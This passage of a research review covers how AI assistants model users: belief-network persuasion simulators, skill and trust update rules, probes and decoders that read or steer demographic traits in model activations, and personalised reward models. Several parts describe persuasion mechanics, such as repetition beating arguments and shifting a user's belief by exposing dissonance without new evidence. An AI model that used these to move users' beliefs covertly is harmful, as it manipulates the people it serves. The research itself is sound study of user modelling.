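| Error in reproducing people's final beliefs and belief changes | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |

The test in the third row is the most useful for developers. The persuader repeated a single sentence stating that the claim was true, or that it was false. The network's belief changed less than it did when GPT-5 gave arguments, but both language models' beliefs changed more. In one case, the plain language model's belief moved by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 after repetition and by 0.003 after GPT-5's arguments. An assistant trained to persuade that simulator could learn that repetition works better than arguments. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the repeated sentence came last against the network, second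 against the plain language model and first against the language model that saw the network.

The evidence that the network predicts people is much weaker. The human-likeness scores are GPT-5.4's ratings of the conversations and belief ratings, so they show only what that model classes as human-like. For the last row, each simulator started from beliefs that a participant had reported, and its results were compared with those of other participants who had started from similar beliefs. The figure for people shows how well one participant's results match another's. The simulators are almost tied, and Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

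The language model given the network did no better on human-likeness than the plain one, so the network's advantage must come from how it updates the beliefs, not from listing them. But the update rule also keeps each step small, and Moore and colleagues did not test a simulated person with a single belief and equally small steps. That test would show whether the separate beliefs matter or only the small steps do.

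### Beliefs that pull on one another

In PersuasionTrace, a belief changes because someone makes an argument. Psychologists have also modelled beliefs that change because they conflict with other beliefs. *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* (Brandt and Sleegers, 2021) treats a person's attitudes and political identities as a network whose members influence one another. It adapts the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. In simulations, the network reproduced six known patterns in political opinion, including that a change in one attitude tends to spread to others.

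Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, tested a related model on survey data. Each belief has a value from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and each pair of beliefs has a tie, which is positive if they tend to go together and negative if they tend to conflict. The dissonance of a belief measures how badly it fits with the others:

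dissonance = sum over the other beliefs of tie × distance between the two values

The probability that the belief moves to a proposed new value is

P(change) = 1 / (1 + e^(interdependence × change in dissonance))

Interdependence is high when the person is paying attention to how her beliefs fit together. If interdependence is zero, every change has a 50% chance of happening, however it affects the dissonance.

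Before the conversation, the receptionist's value for "the rota is illegal" is −0.5, for "I was right to object" −0.4, and for "my manager ignores rules" −0.6. Her belief that she was right has a tie of 0.3 to the first belief and 0.2 to the third, so its dissonance is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.07. Raising it to 0.6 would increase the dissonance to 0.57, so with an interdependence of 4 that change has a probability of only 12%. If the assistant convinces her that the rota is illegal and moves that belief to 0.8, staying at −0.4 gives a dissonance of 0.40, while moving to 0.6 gives 0.30. The probability of the same change is then 60%, although the assistant has said nothing about whether she was right to object. Her belief about her manager still lowers the probability, which would be 88% if that belief had also risen to 0.8.

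A single number for her general attitude would lose some of this. According to an announcement for a seminar at Stockholm University, researchers usually average a person's opinions into one scale, which loses the connections between them. Suppose one user has values of 0, 0 and 0 for these beliefs, and another has 0.9, 0 and −0.9. Both average 0, but with the ties above, the second user's middle belief has a dissonance of 0.45 and the first user's has none. The average is not a sufficient state, because the model predicts different behaviour from these two users.

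Dalege and van der Does followed 979 Americans who rated 20 beliefs about genetically modified food or childhood vaccines four times over about 30 days. Some beliefs were moral, such as whether vaccines benefit children, and others were about what doctors, family or other groups think. People with more dissonance changed their beliefs more. The correlation was 0.24 during the session in which most participants read a scientific message, and 0.13 over about the next ten days. Dissonance also fell during that session but not afterwards, which fits the idea that people resolve conflicts they are attending to.

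These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people changed. Dissonance by itself does not predict the direction of the change, and 38% of participants became more sceptical on average. Still, the results suggest that an assistant could change a belief by pointing out a conflict the user had not noticed, without offering new evidence.

*Networks of beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) extends the model to include what a person thinks other people believe. It distinguishes three kinds of conflict: among her own beliefs, between her beliefs and those she attributes to others, and between what she thinks others believe and what they do believe. A person may attend to one kind more than another. If the receptionist cares most about agreeing with her colleagues, learning what they think of the rota could matter more to her than reading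 the law.

### Rules for skill and trust

The standard model of skill is knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for tutoring software. It tracks one number for each skill, the probability L that the student has mastered it. Three further numbers describe the task: the chance of a correct answer without mastery (guess), the chance of a mistake despite mastery (slip), and the chance of learning the skill from one attempt (learn). After a correct answer, the model first revises its estimate and then allows for learning:

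L after the answer = L × (1 − slip) / [L × (1 − slip) + (1 − L) × guess]

new L = L after the answer + (1 − L after the answer) × learn

Suppose the receptionist has a 30% chance of knowing how to write a lookup formula, with a guess rate of 0.2, a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.15. If she writes one correctly without help, the estimate rises to 66%, and allowing for learning raises it to 71%. If she gets it wrong, the calculation replaces 1 − slip with slip and guess with 1 − guess, and the estimate falls to 19% after allowing for learning.

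Now suppose she pastes in the assistant's formula. Someone without the skill can do this about as reliably as someone who has it, so the guess rate is about 0.9. The correct result then leaves the estimate at 30%, and if she learns nothing from pasting, it stays there. In this model, then, two people can hand in the same work while only one improves. To distinguish them, the modeller needs to record whether each had help and what they did with it. The basic version assumes that nobody forgets a skill, so it would need another parameter to represent skills that fade through disuse.

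For trust, Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang proposed a model for people working with robots that keeps two running totals, one for good experiences and one for bad:

trust = good total / (good total + bad total)

Each success adds a fixed amount to the good total, and each failure adds a fixed, often larger, amount to the bad total. If the receptionist starts with totals of 6 and 4, her trust is 0.6. A success worth 1 raises it to 0.64, and a failure worth 3 lowers it to 0.46. A colleague with totals of 60 and 40 also has a trust of 0.6, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.58. A single coordinate for trust would have the same value for both users, so even this part of the state requires two numbers.

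Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that a failure can affect trust only if the user notices it. A modeller should therefore update the estimate of a user's trust based on the failures the user discovers, which cannot be determined from the assistant's error rate alone.

The parts also affect one another. If the receptionist stops trusting the assistant, its next argument about the rota should persuade her less. A modeller could add this to the rule in PersuasionTrace by multiplying the force of each argument by her trust. Moore and colleagues left both relational trust and threats to a person's identity out of their simulator.

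### Whether one user's data can support so many parts

Each part adds numbers to estimate. Twenty beliefs can have up to 190 ties between them. Knowledge tracing needs a starting estimate and three other numbers for each skill, and the trust model needs two starting totals and two step sizes. A dataset such as PRISM has only a handful of conversations for each person, which is too few to estimate all these numbers.

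The usual solution is to use the same rules for everyone and let only the current values vary from person to person, just as factorized models share their scoring functions. Dalege and van der Does estimated one set of ties from the whole sample and assumed that it held for each individual, which they supported with further checks. They also found that the ties could stay the same across all four measurements while interdependence changed. But people may connect their beliefs differently. Grossmann, in *How we connect our political beliefs*, reports Mark Brandt's finding that opinions that go together across society do not necessarily go together in one person's mind. Moore and colleagues likewise note that people may differ in which beliefs matter to a claim. If the receptionist's decision to retrain depends mainly on her rent, a network about her talent for numbers will predict her decision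 poorly, even if its probabilities fit the average person well.

The modeller also chooses which parts to separate. Ma and colleagues track intentions and emotions but have no separate field for trust or skill. ARGUS tracks tasks, while Wang and colleagues separate parts of the user largely by how quickly they change. The receptionist's statement "I am good with numbers" could count as a belief or as part of her self-image, and the choice decides which rule applies to it. A wrong rule can exclude real effects. In the simulator by Ma and colleagues, a request for information never changes what the user wants. Yet a question such as "What would you do if you left this job?" might give the receptionist a new goal.

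Defenders of structured states can answer that a modeller can measure some parts directly instead of inferring them all from choices between answers. PersuasionTrace asked participants about each belief in the network before and after the conversation. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (2024) uses a survey task called the conceptual similarity task to measure the connections among one person's beliefs, so the modeller doesn't have to rely on connections estimated from the population. A test taken without AI help can measure skill, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers. These methods also tie the labels to measurements outside the model, because a number called "skill" then has to predict a test score.

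Moore and colleagues warn that asking people the same question repeatedly can change their behaviour and may encourage them to keep their answers stable. They measured the related beliefs for only one claim, and think that doing so for many would require more efficient ways of asking. A receptionist who wants help with her rota is also unlikely to take a spreadsheet test first. An assistant could instead watch whether she edits a formula before using it, but she might leave it alone because she trusts the assistant, lacks the skill to change it, or is in a hurry.

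## The case for describing the user in words or in a language model's activations

A modeller who builds a structured state has to choose its fields before the conversation begins. Suppose the receptionist then says that she can't retrain yet, because her night shifts pay for her father's care and her brother has stopped contributing. That explains a lot about what she will do next, but few modellers would have included a field for it. Some researchers therefore prefer a state without fixed fields. It could be text, such as a written profile or notes from past conversations, or a language model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes the conversation.

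The simulated users built by Wang and colleagues show the appeal of describing a user in words. Each user's state has fixed headings, under which a language model writes sentences. The entry for an emotion gives its strength, target and cause, and the entry for trust gives the reason it rose or fell. A trust score of 0.6 can't record that the receptionist's trust fell because a formula put two people on the same shift. An assistant that had this reason in writing could predict that she will check the next rota formula but may still accept what it tells her about the law.

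### Reading traits from activations

A linear probe tests whether activations contain a particular fact about the user. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability with the same curve as the Bradley-Terry rule. Researchers fit the weights to conversations with users whose traits they know. Suppose a model had only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, and a probe for gender had the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 0.8, so the probe gives a 69% probability that the user is a woman.

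The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Subtracting them from the activations lowers the total to −0.61 and the probability to 35%. If the model then writes as though to a man, the direction affects its answers and is not merely correlated with the user's gender.

In 2024 researchers built a dashboard that displayed a model's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class next to the chat. Users could change an estimate, and the system adjusted the activations to match, which changed the model's later answers.

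A model can encode such traits even when users don't state them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 invented messages whose writers stated their gender, race and class. Given one message from a woman and one from a man, the probes for the three largest models scored the woman's as more female over 98% of the time. The same probes also responded to names and jobs alone. Across occupations, the gender score rose with the real share of women in the job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. The probes would therefore probably score a hospital receptionist as female even if she mentioned only her job. Pushing a model's activations along the race direction moved its guess about where the user's parents came from between Nigeria and France.

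*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about the user, such as slang or hobbies. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The more a hint changed the activations, the more it tended to change the films, with a correlation of up to 0.87. When a conversation hinted at two traits, such as race and age, the changes in the activations roughly added up, but the films changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. A short vector with one number per trait could therefore describe the changes in the activations fairly well, but a weighted sum of those numbers would overestimate the effect on the answers.

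### Decoders that answer open questions

Each probe answers one question, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder to answer any question about a model's activations in words. They gave a language model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary prompt. They then inserted its activations into a second copy of the model, which they trained as the decoder to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?" For some training examples, they supplied only the activations from the ordinary prompt, so that the decoder couldn't simply read the instruction from its own activations. On a test of facts about named subjects, such as which sport an athlete plays, the decoder beat linear probes by 32 percentage points.

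In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research organisation Transluce used this method to study two Llama 3.1 models' beliefs about their users. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the researchers defined them by the models' behaviour. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

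Their training data, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from religion to how often someone exercises. In each example, a system prompt reveals an attribute and the user asks a question whose answer should depend on it. Choi and colleagues kept only the examples in which the model acted on the information, which left about 79,000 for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger. They tested the decoders on new attributes, on self-descriptions written by language models, and on real conversations from PRISM.

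On the real conversations, the smaller model's decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, against 56% when Choi and colleagues asked the model directly. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. For the larger model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, and asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the format. These are poor estimates of the user's gender, since guessing at random between male and female would be right about half the time. For less sensitive attributes, asking the model directly often worked well.

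Choi and colleagues also tested whether the activations the decoder relies on influence the model's answers. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder changed its answer, say from "female" to "male", then put the adjusted activations back into the model and had it write a short biography of the user. The biography usually changed too when the decoder read every layer, but it changed much less when the decoder read a single middle layer. A decoder can therefore read a trait accurately from activations that have little influence on the model's behaviour. In a second test, they increased the activity of small groups of neurons that another method had linked to France, India or South Korea. The model's answers shifted towards the country, and so did the decoder's, although its training had included no such changes.

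Nearly all of this evidence concerns demographic traits in artificial conversations. For PRISM, Choi and colleagues found usable test questions only for gender, and only for the smaller model. When they asked that model for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman.

### Why a short vector suits traits better than particular beliefs

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to compress a model's representation of its user directly. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, emotional state and trust in AI, for some 58,000 prompts and conversations, many of them real. They then reduced the model's activations to 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. The numbers had to contain enough information for the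 copy to give the same answers.

The 128 numbers predicted the answers almost as well as the full activations did. For one Llama model, probes scored 0.67 from the 128 numbers and 0.70 from all 4,096 activations, where 1 is perfect. This supports the small-vector view for traits of this kind. But the 13 questions have only 44 possible answers in total, and because the probabilities for each question must sum to one, only 31 of them can vary freely, which 128 numbers can easily represent. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions shapes the vector, which may leave out other parts of what the model represents about the user.

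The attributes for trusting the AI, tolerating its errors, being friendly and having good intentions also shared almost the same direction. A model with this geometry may not clearly distinguish a receptionist who has stopped trusting its formulas from one who has become hostile. So even where a few directions are enough to describe how the assistant represents her, they may be the wrong ones for describing the receptionist herself.

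There is less evidence on particular beliefs, and it points the other way. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, took 121 claims, such as that honey goes bad, and had a language model play users who believed, doubted or rejected each one. After several turns on other topics, a probe identified the user's attitude from a small model's activations with 81.7% accuracy on claims it had not seen in training, compared with 57.9% for a method that only counted words. But the direction separating believers from disbelievers differed from claim to claim, with an average similarity of about 0.15, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Kamdar prevented the model from attending to the message in which the user revealed the belief, accuracy fell to about 40%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

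The model therefore seems to look up a belief in the conversation when it becomes relevant instead of carrying it forward in a summary. The probe worked on new claims, so there must be some shared signal for "the user believes this", but that signal is useful only alongside the text that identifies the claim. A dedicated direction is worth having for a trait such as age, which affects answers on thousands of topics, whereas the receptionist's belief about her rota affects very few. If each such belief needs its own direction, the vector grows with every belief the modeller tracks. However, Kamdar's attempts to change the model's behaviour along these directions failed, and larger models may represent beliefs differently.

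### The assistant's picture is not the user

The main objection to using activations is that these methods recover the assistant's representation of the user, which may be wrong. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that this representation is what they are studying. In their data, most of the vector was the same for everyone, and this shared part described a middle-income European man with no political leanings. If a male colleague of the receptionist mentioned his job, the model's representation of him might shift towards a woman, and a perfect decoder would reproduce the mistake.

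The assistant's picture of the user helps predict what the assistant will recommend. If it wrongly treats the receptionist as wealthy, it may recommend an expensive course, and predicting that recommendation requires knowing its mistaken estimate. But predicting her response requires knowing her real finances.

A probe learns to predict whatever labels its designer chooses. Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers as labels, but a researcher could instead use the receptionist's score on a spreadsheet test. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) used activations to predict properties of the people who wrote the texts, including mood, empathy and distress. A single summary state for each writer was rarely the best predictor by itself, but adding it to the activations for the words gave the best results.

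Better labels still can't supply evidence that the conversation lacks. A language model computes its activations from the conversation, so anything they contain about the receptionist comes from her messages and what the model has learned about people in general. If the transcript doesn't show whether she understood the formula she pasted in, the activations can only support a guess.

### How well written profiles predict people

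Written profiles can also be wrong, but researchers can check them against people's later choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) did this with 854 people from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In its method, a language model guesses which of two answers a person preferred and explains why. The method keeps explanations that led to correct guesses, checks them against more of the person's choices, and turns them into a short written persona. It also selects some past choices to show as examples. The table gives the share of new choices that Llama 3.3 70B predicted correctly.

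| Information about the user, in the test by Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

With this model, the gain came from the examples, and the persona added nothing. Personas helped a smaller model more. Given both personas and examples, the smaller model beat a method that learns a vector for each user on Chatbot Arena (61.6% to 54.9%) but lost to it on PRISM (55.2% to 58.2%). A reward model trained on many people's choices, with no information about the individual, did better than any of these. Its largest version scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, and adding personas to it made no reliable difference. The personas did reflect the people they described to some extent. A language model judged that 56% of them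 matched what the person had said they wanted from an assistant, compared with about 46% when the statement came from a random person.

A profile is also a compression, and it can lose important details. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, trained a language model to write profiles from people's shopping histories, rewarding profiles that helped predict the next purchase. For clothing, a second model that read only the profile picked the right purchase from a list 43.2% of the time, almost as often as when it read the full history (43.8%). But the profile lost much of the information about how customers rated their purchases. Predictions of star ratings from the profile alone were off by 1.60 stars on average, compared with 1.05 from the full history. Adding the last ten purchases to the profile raised accuracy on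 the purchase task to 55.7% and cut the rating error to 1.02 stars.

In the same experiments, text profiles transferred better to a new kind of product. A standard recommender that learns vectors from clothing purchases ranked the next clothing purchase in its top ten, out of 100 items, 53% of the time, compared with 41% for the system that used text profiles. When Tan and colleagues applied both to books without retraining, the recommender fell to 37% and the profile system reached 50%. A description such as "prefers practical things" can apply to books as well as clothes, while a vector learned from clothing purchases may not.

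### Updating a text

It is hard to write an equation for how a text description changes. Dean and Morgenstern could prove where repeated recommendations lead because their rule adds vectors and rescales the result, which can't be done with paragraphs. There is also no agreed way to measure how much a written profile has changed, since replacing half the words can leave its meaning intact and adding "not" can reverse it. A language model can rewrite the profile after each message, but nothing guarantees that the profile will change as the person would. In PersuasionTrace, for instance, the plain language-model simulator's belief changed more after bare repetition than after arguments.

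*Lost with a Map* (2026) points out that a detail that is no longer true can remain represented at the place where it entered the conversation. If the receptionist says in March that she wants to retrain and in June that she doesn't, an assistant that keeps both statements has to work out which one is current. An assistant may also use only part of what it has stored. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that assemble a different working state for each request, so a question about formulas might bring up her spreadsheet errors but not her plans.

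*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) uses both kinds of state. A compact user state changes from turn to turn with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the assistant's last action, much as in the framework of Carroll and colleagues. A separate memory stores concrete facts as text, and the assistant retrieves those that fit the current state and the conversation. For the receptionist, the compact state might record how open she is to advice, and the memory might record her father's care and her brother's missing payments. The probabilities describe changes only in the compact state, so if her brother starts paying again and she becomes willing to retrain, the model can predict her willingness only if the compact state also reflects the payments.

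## How many personal dimensions people's choices reveal

Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain from giving PReF more than six scoring functions, which suggests that about six numbers are enough to describe a person's taste in answers. However, GPT-4o made the choices in that test, playing PRISM participants from their self-descriptions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o plays these participants by giving it each person's profile and conversations with four models, then having it guess which model the person had ranked first. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. By comparison, the model that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time. The six dimensions may therefore describe GPT-4o's role-playing more than the participants' preferences, and finding out would require choices that people made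 themselves.

### Splitting each user's weights in two

A model with personal weights can predict choices better than an older model without having learned anything about individuals, because it may simply have a better idea of what most people like. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate these two sources of accuracy. It scores answers with the same kind of weighted sum as LoRe, but splits the weights:

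user's weights = shared weights + personal weights

The shared weights are the same for everyone, and a user's personal weights are the difference between their total weights and the shared ones. Suppose the shared weights are 0.8 on conciseness and 0.6 on warmth. The receptionist's total weights were 1.2 and 0.5, so her personal weights are 0.4 and −0.1. Her colleague's totals were −0.4 and 1.0, so the colleague's personal weights are −1.2 and 0.4. With both shared and personal weights, the model gives the receptionist a 60% chance of choosing the terse answer and her colleague a 30% chance. With the personal weights set to zero, it gives both of them 53%. Where personal differences matter, removing the personal weights should make the model worse at predicting choices that were not used to fit it.

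Eldagla and colleagues tried this on two datasets of real choices. They used 1,029 participants from PRISM, with a median of 15 test choices each. The other dataset, Community Alignment, comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), in which 3,603 annotators in five countries picked the best of four answers to each prompt. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 of these annotators, all with English-language data and at least 50 usable pairs of answers. The 200 annotators had a median of 225 pairs each, a fifth of which were used for testing.

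The model was fitted to Community Alignment with 1, 5, 8, 10 or 20 dimensions, five times each from different random starts. Removing the personal weights changed test accuracy by −0.0007, plus or minus 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test choices. The full model predicted about 67% of choices correctly, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model it was built on, but the whole gain came from the shared weights.

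They also scored each person's choices using the weights of another, randomly chosen person. On both datasets, this worked about as well as using the person's own weights. PReF's test with volunteers did not include this comparison.

The fitting procedure penalises large personal weights, and the strongest penalty tried in the initial search worked best. This could have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues also removed the penalty, but the personal weights still added nothing. They also didn't help for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs each.

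Personal weights made predictions for new users slightly worse in one test, although new users are supposed to benefit most from short vectors. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 annotators, froze everything except the personal weights, and estimated those for 60 others. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of the newcomers' choices. Adding personal weights lowered this to 65.4% when they were learned from five pairs and 66.1% when they were learned from 50, because with so little data they mostly fitted noise.

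### Planting differences to test the method

A method that finds no personal differences may be bad at finding them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who each liked some qualities in an answer and disliked others. All 60 judged answers from the same pool, and they disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the pairs. In one run, a single set of weights for all users predicted 52% of choices, barely better than chance, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own weights predicted their choices more accurately than another user's weights did, by 40 percentage points.

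They then added an artificial difference in taste to PRISM itself. They assigned the participants to two groups with opposite tastes, and to match those tastes they altered the numbers representing the real answers and changed which answer counted as chosen. With about 15 pairs per person, test accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So 15 pairs can be enough to detect a personal preference if it is strong.

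However, the planted preferences were much clearer than most real ones. The artificial users always chose the answer that suited them better, and Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs where a user had almost no preference. Even so, when the method had to tell the artificial users apart, it matched only about half of them to their own tastes. These tests make it unlikely that PRISM participants have strong, steady differences along directions the model can represent. But the method could easily have missed weaker differences, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge.

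### The error in LoRe's code

These results conflict with those of Bose and colleagues, who reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices by new PRISM users, compared with 61.0% for a single model shared by all users. LoRe had fewer than four examples per user on average, so a gain of ten percentage points would be strong evidence for short personal vectors.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, it reached about 98% accuracy on PRISM. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model wrapped in square brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the preferred answer by its lack of brackets. Testing on new choices did not expose the error, because the test answers had the same formatting. When both answers were formatted alike, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the pretrained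 reward model.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's designers told them privately that a preprocessing bug had affected the published accuracies. The paper reports 71.0% and the released code produces 98%, so the size of the effect is unclear.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored about three points below the pretrained model. It fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of the test choices, so it had largely memorised the training data. Eldagla and colleagues attribute this to the way LoRe controls its weights, since their own method fitted only 72.5% of the training choices but predicted more of the test choices.

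### Studies that found some personal signal

The best evidence for personal differences comes from Kirk and colleagues, who brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. They had trained one model on everyone's PRISM choices and another that also learned a representation of each participant, which works much like the weights in a factorized reward model. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: these two, the original model, and one with a description of the participant in its prompt.

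| Model, in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues | Chosen as best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's choices, with a personal representation | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Original model with a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's choices. Participants preferred the personal model to the other trained model about 53% of the time, a borderline significant difference. After full conversations, they rated it 1.46 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, but the two models did not differ reliably in how often participants ranked them first. Participants never tried a model fitted to somebody else, so the small advantage might also come from the personal model's extra parameters. Still, choices from 2023 may have helped in 2025, and 92% of participants said that the preferences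 they had written down in 2023 still described them.

Predictions of people's choices may improve more when they also draw on people's reasons for choosing. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared answers, then watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud. A language model read up to eight of an annotator's past judgements and predicted new ones, which could favour either answer or neither. These examples raised its accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points, with the largest gains coming from the spoken explanations. Some of this gain may come from information about the individual annotator, but the examples could also help by showing how annotators in general judge such answers.

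Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 40 paid workers who had each compared thousands of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 choices from each training worker, LoRe correctly predicted 66.5% of choices, compared with 63.7% for a single shared model. This evidence is uncertain because Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the test, but small differences between workers should be easier to detect with thousands of judgements from each.

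Other recent gains are harder to interpret. *P-GenRM* (2026) outperformed larger models on real choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. It scores answers on criteria tailored to the user, such as openness or philosophical engagement, so its advantage could come from better criteria as well as from knowledge of the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding user profiles to models based on Llama 3.1 8B improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area, by up to about seven points. But the three annotators in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) saw only a marginal benefit in personalised answers. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three benchmarks with constructed or simulated users, so its results cannot measure how much real people differ.

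### Why personal weights might add nothing

People can differ in ways that never affect their choices, because the answers on offer are too similar, so the null result does not show that people are alike. Suppose the receptionist would like the assistant to mention her faith when she talks about caring for her father. If none of the answers mentions faith, her choices cannot reveal this preference, however many she makes.

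Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in five countries sets of four answers, including three selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts, their English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, the set contained one with traditional values just 15% of the time. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

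*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found the same uniformity in open-ended writing. In its test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Using several models, as PRISM did, therefore adds less variety than one would expect.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that this uniformity limits what models can learn from PRISM. They had GPT-4o choose between PRISM's original answers according to a single value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. The trained models expressed the value barely more often than before. When the researchers replaced the original answers with deliberately varied ones, the trained models beat the original models on that value about 70% to 90% of the time.

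This explanation works less well for Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues designed to avoid the problem. Each conversation opened with three deliberately different answers and one default, yet Eldagla and colleagues found no personal signal in this dataset either. They kept only the English data, which may have removed some of the cultural variation. The differences between people may also be less stable than the survey suggests. Each participant saw about seven prompts on each of the two main value dimensions, so the scores of people with identical values would have differed by chance.

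People are also inconsistent, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They may have had a mild preference in every pair and followed it 80% of the time. Two choices would then agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. Or they may have had a firm preference in 36% of the pairs and chosen at random in the rest, which also gives 68% agreement but limits even a perfect model to 68% accuracy. The shared weights of Eldagla and colleagues already reached 67% on different data, so there may be little room for personal weights to improve predictions.

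Inconsistency also makes weak preferences slow to detect. Suppose the average user picks the warmer of two answers 50% of the time and the receptionist picks it 55% of the time. After 15 choices, the standard error of her rate is about 13 percentage points, too large to detect a 5-point difference. After 225 choices it is still more than 3 points, and it takes 400 choices to reach 2.5 points, half the difference. Few people in either dataset made that many choices, and the calculation assumes the modeller already knows to look at warmth.

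Finally, the model may represent the answers badly. Eldagla and colleagues described each answer with 4,096 numbers from a reward model trained to score quality for everyone. Those numbers could omit qualities on which people disagree, or represent them in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. Results from He and colleagues suggest this, since annotators' explanations added information beyond their choices. But that study used different people and a different kind of model, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right for PRISM or Community Alignment.

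### How many rankings a short vector can express

Even with unlimited data, a short vector restricts which preferences a user can have in the model. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of “Low” Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, proved a limit for systems that rank items by dot products. Take n items with fixed vectors of d numbers each, and let the taste vector vary freely. The number of different top-K lists, counting the order of the items, is then at most

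n^min(K, 2d)

With 1,000 items, there are about 10^30 possible top-ten lists. If the taste vector has two numbers, 2d is 4, and the model can produce at most 1,000^4 = 10^12 of those lists, or about one in 10^18.

The proof works by counting the places where the ranking changes. Two items swap places only when the taste vector crosses the boundary where their affinities are equal. With two-number vectors, each boundary is a straight line through the origin. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, so at most 499,500 lines divide the plane into at most 999,000 wedges. All users within a wedge get the same ranking, so there are at most 999,000 rankings, far fewer than the general formula allows. With one-number vectors, there are only two rankings, one the reverse of the other.

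If we add a historical comedy with the vector (0.5, 0.5) to the comedy (1, 0) and the history film (0, 1), a user's affinity for the new film is always exactly halfway between her affinities for the other two, so it can never be her favourite. The model can therefore represent only two of the six possible rankings of these films. A third number for how well a film mixes its genres would solve the problem.

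The formula no longer rules out any lists once 2d reaches K. For top-ten lists, this happens at five dimensions, so the formula places no limit on a six-number vector like PReF's. But it is only an upper bound, so such a vector may still be unable to produce every list. Ohsaka and Togashi also proved that, for well-chosen items, the number of possible rankings grows exponentially with the dimension. They point out that their theorem does not identify which rankings are possible, so a small set of rankings that matter in practice might still be impossible to produce.

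### The older evidence on popularity bias

Ohsaka and Togashi studied this question because short vectors seemed to push recommenders towards popular items. They trained a standard form of matrix factorisation on film ratings, song plays and product reviews, using 64 to 4,096 dimensions for films and songs and 8 to 512 for products. The models whose vectors had the fewest dimensions recommended the most popular items far more often. As dimensions were added, accuracy stopped improving at about 1,024 on the film data but kept rising on the other two datasets.

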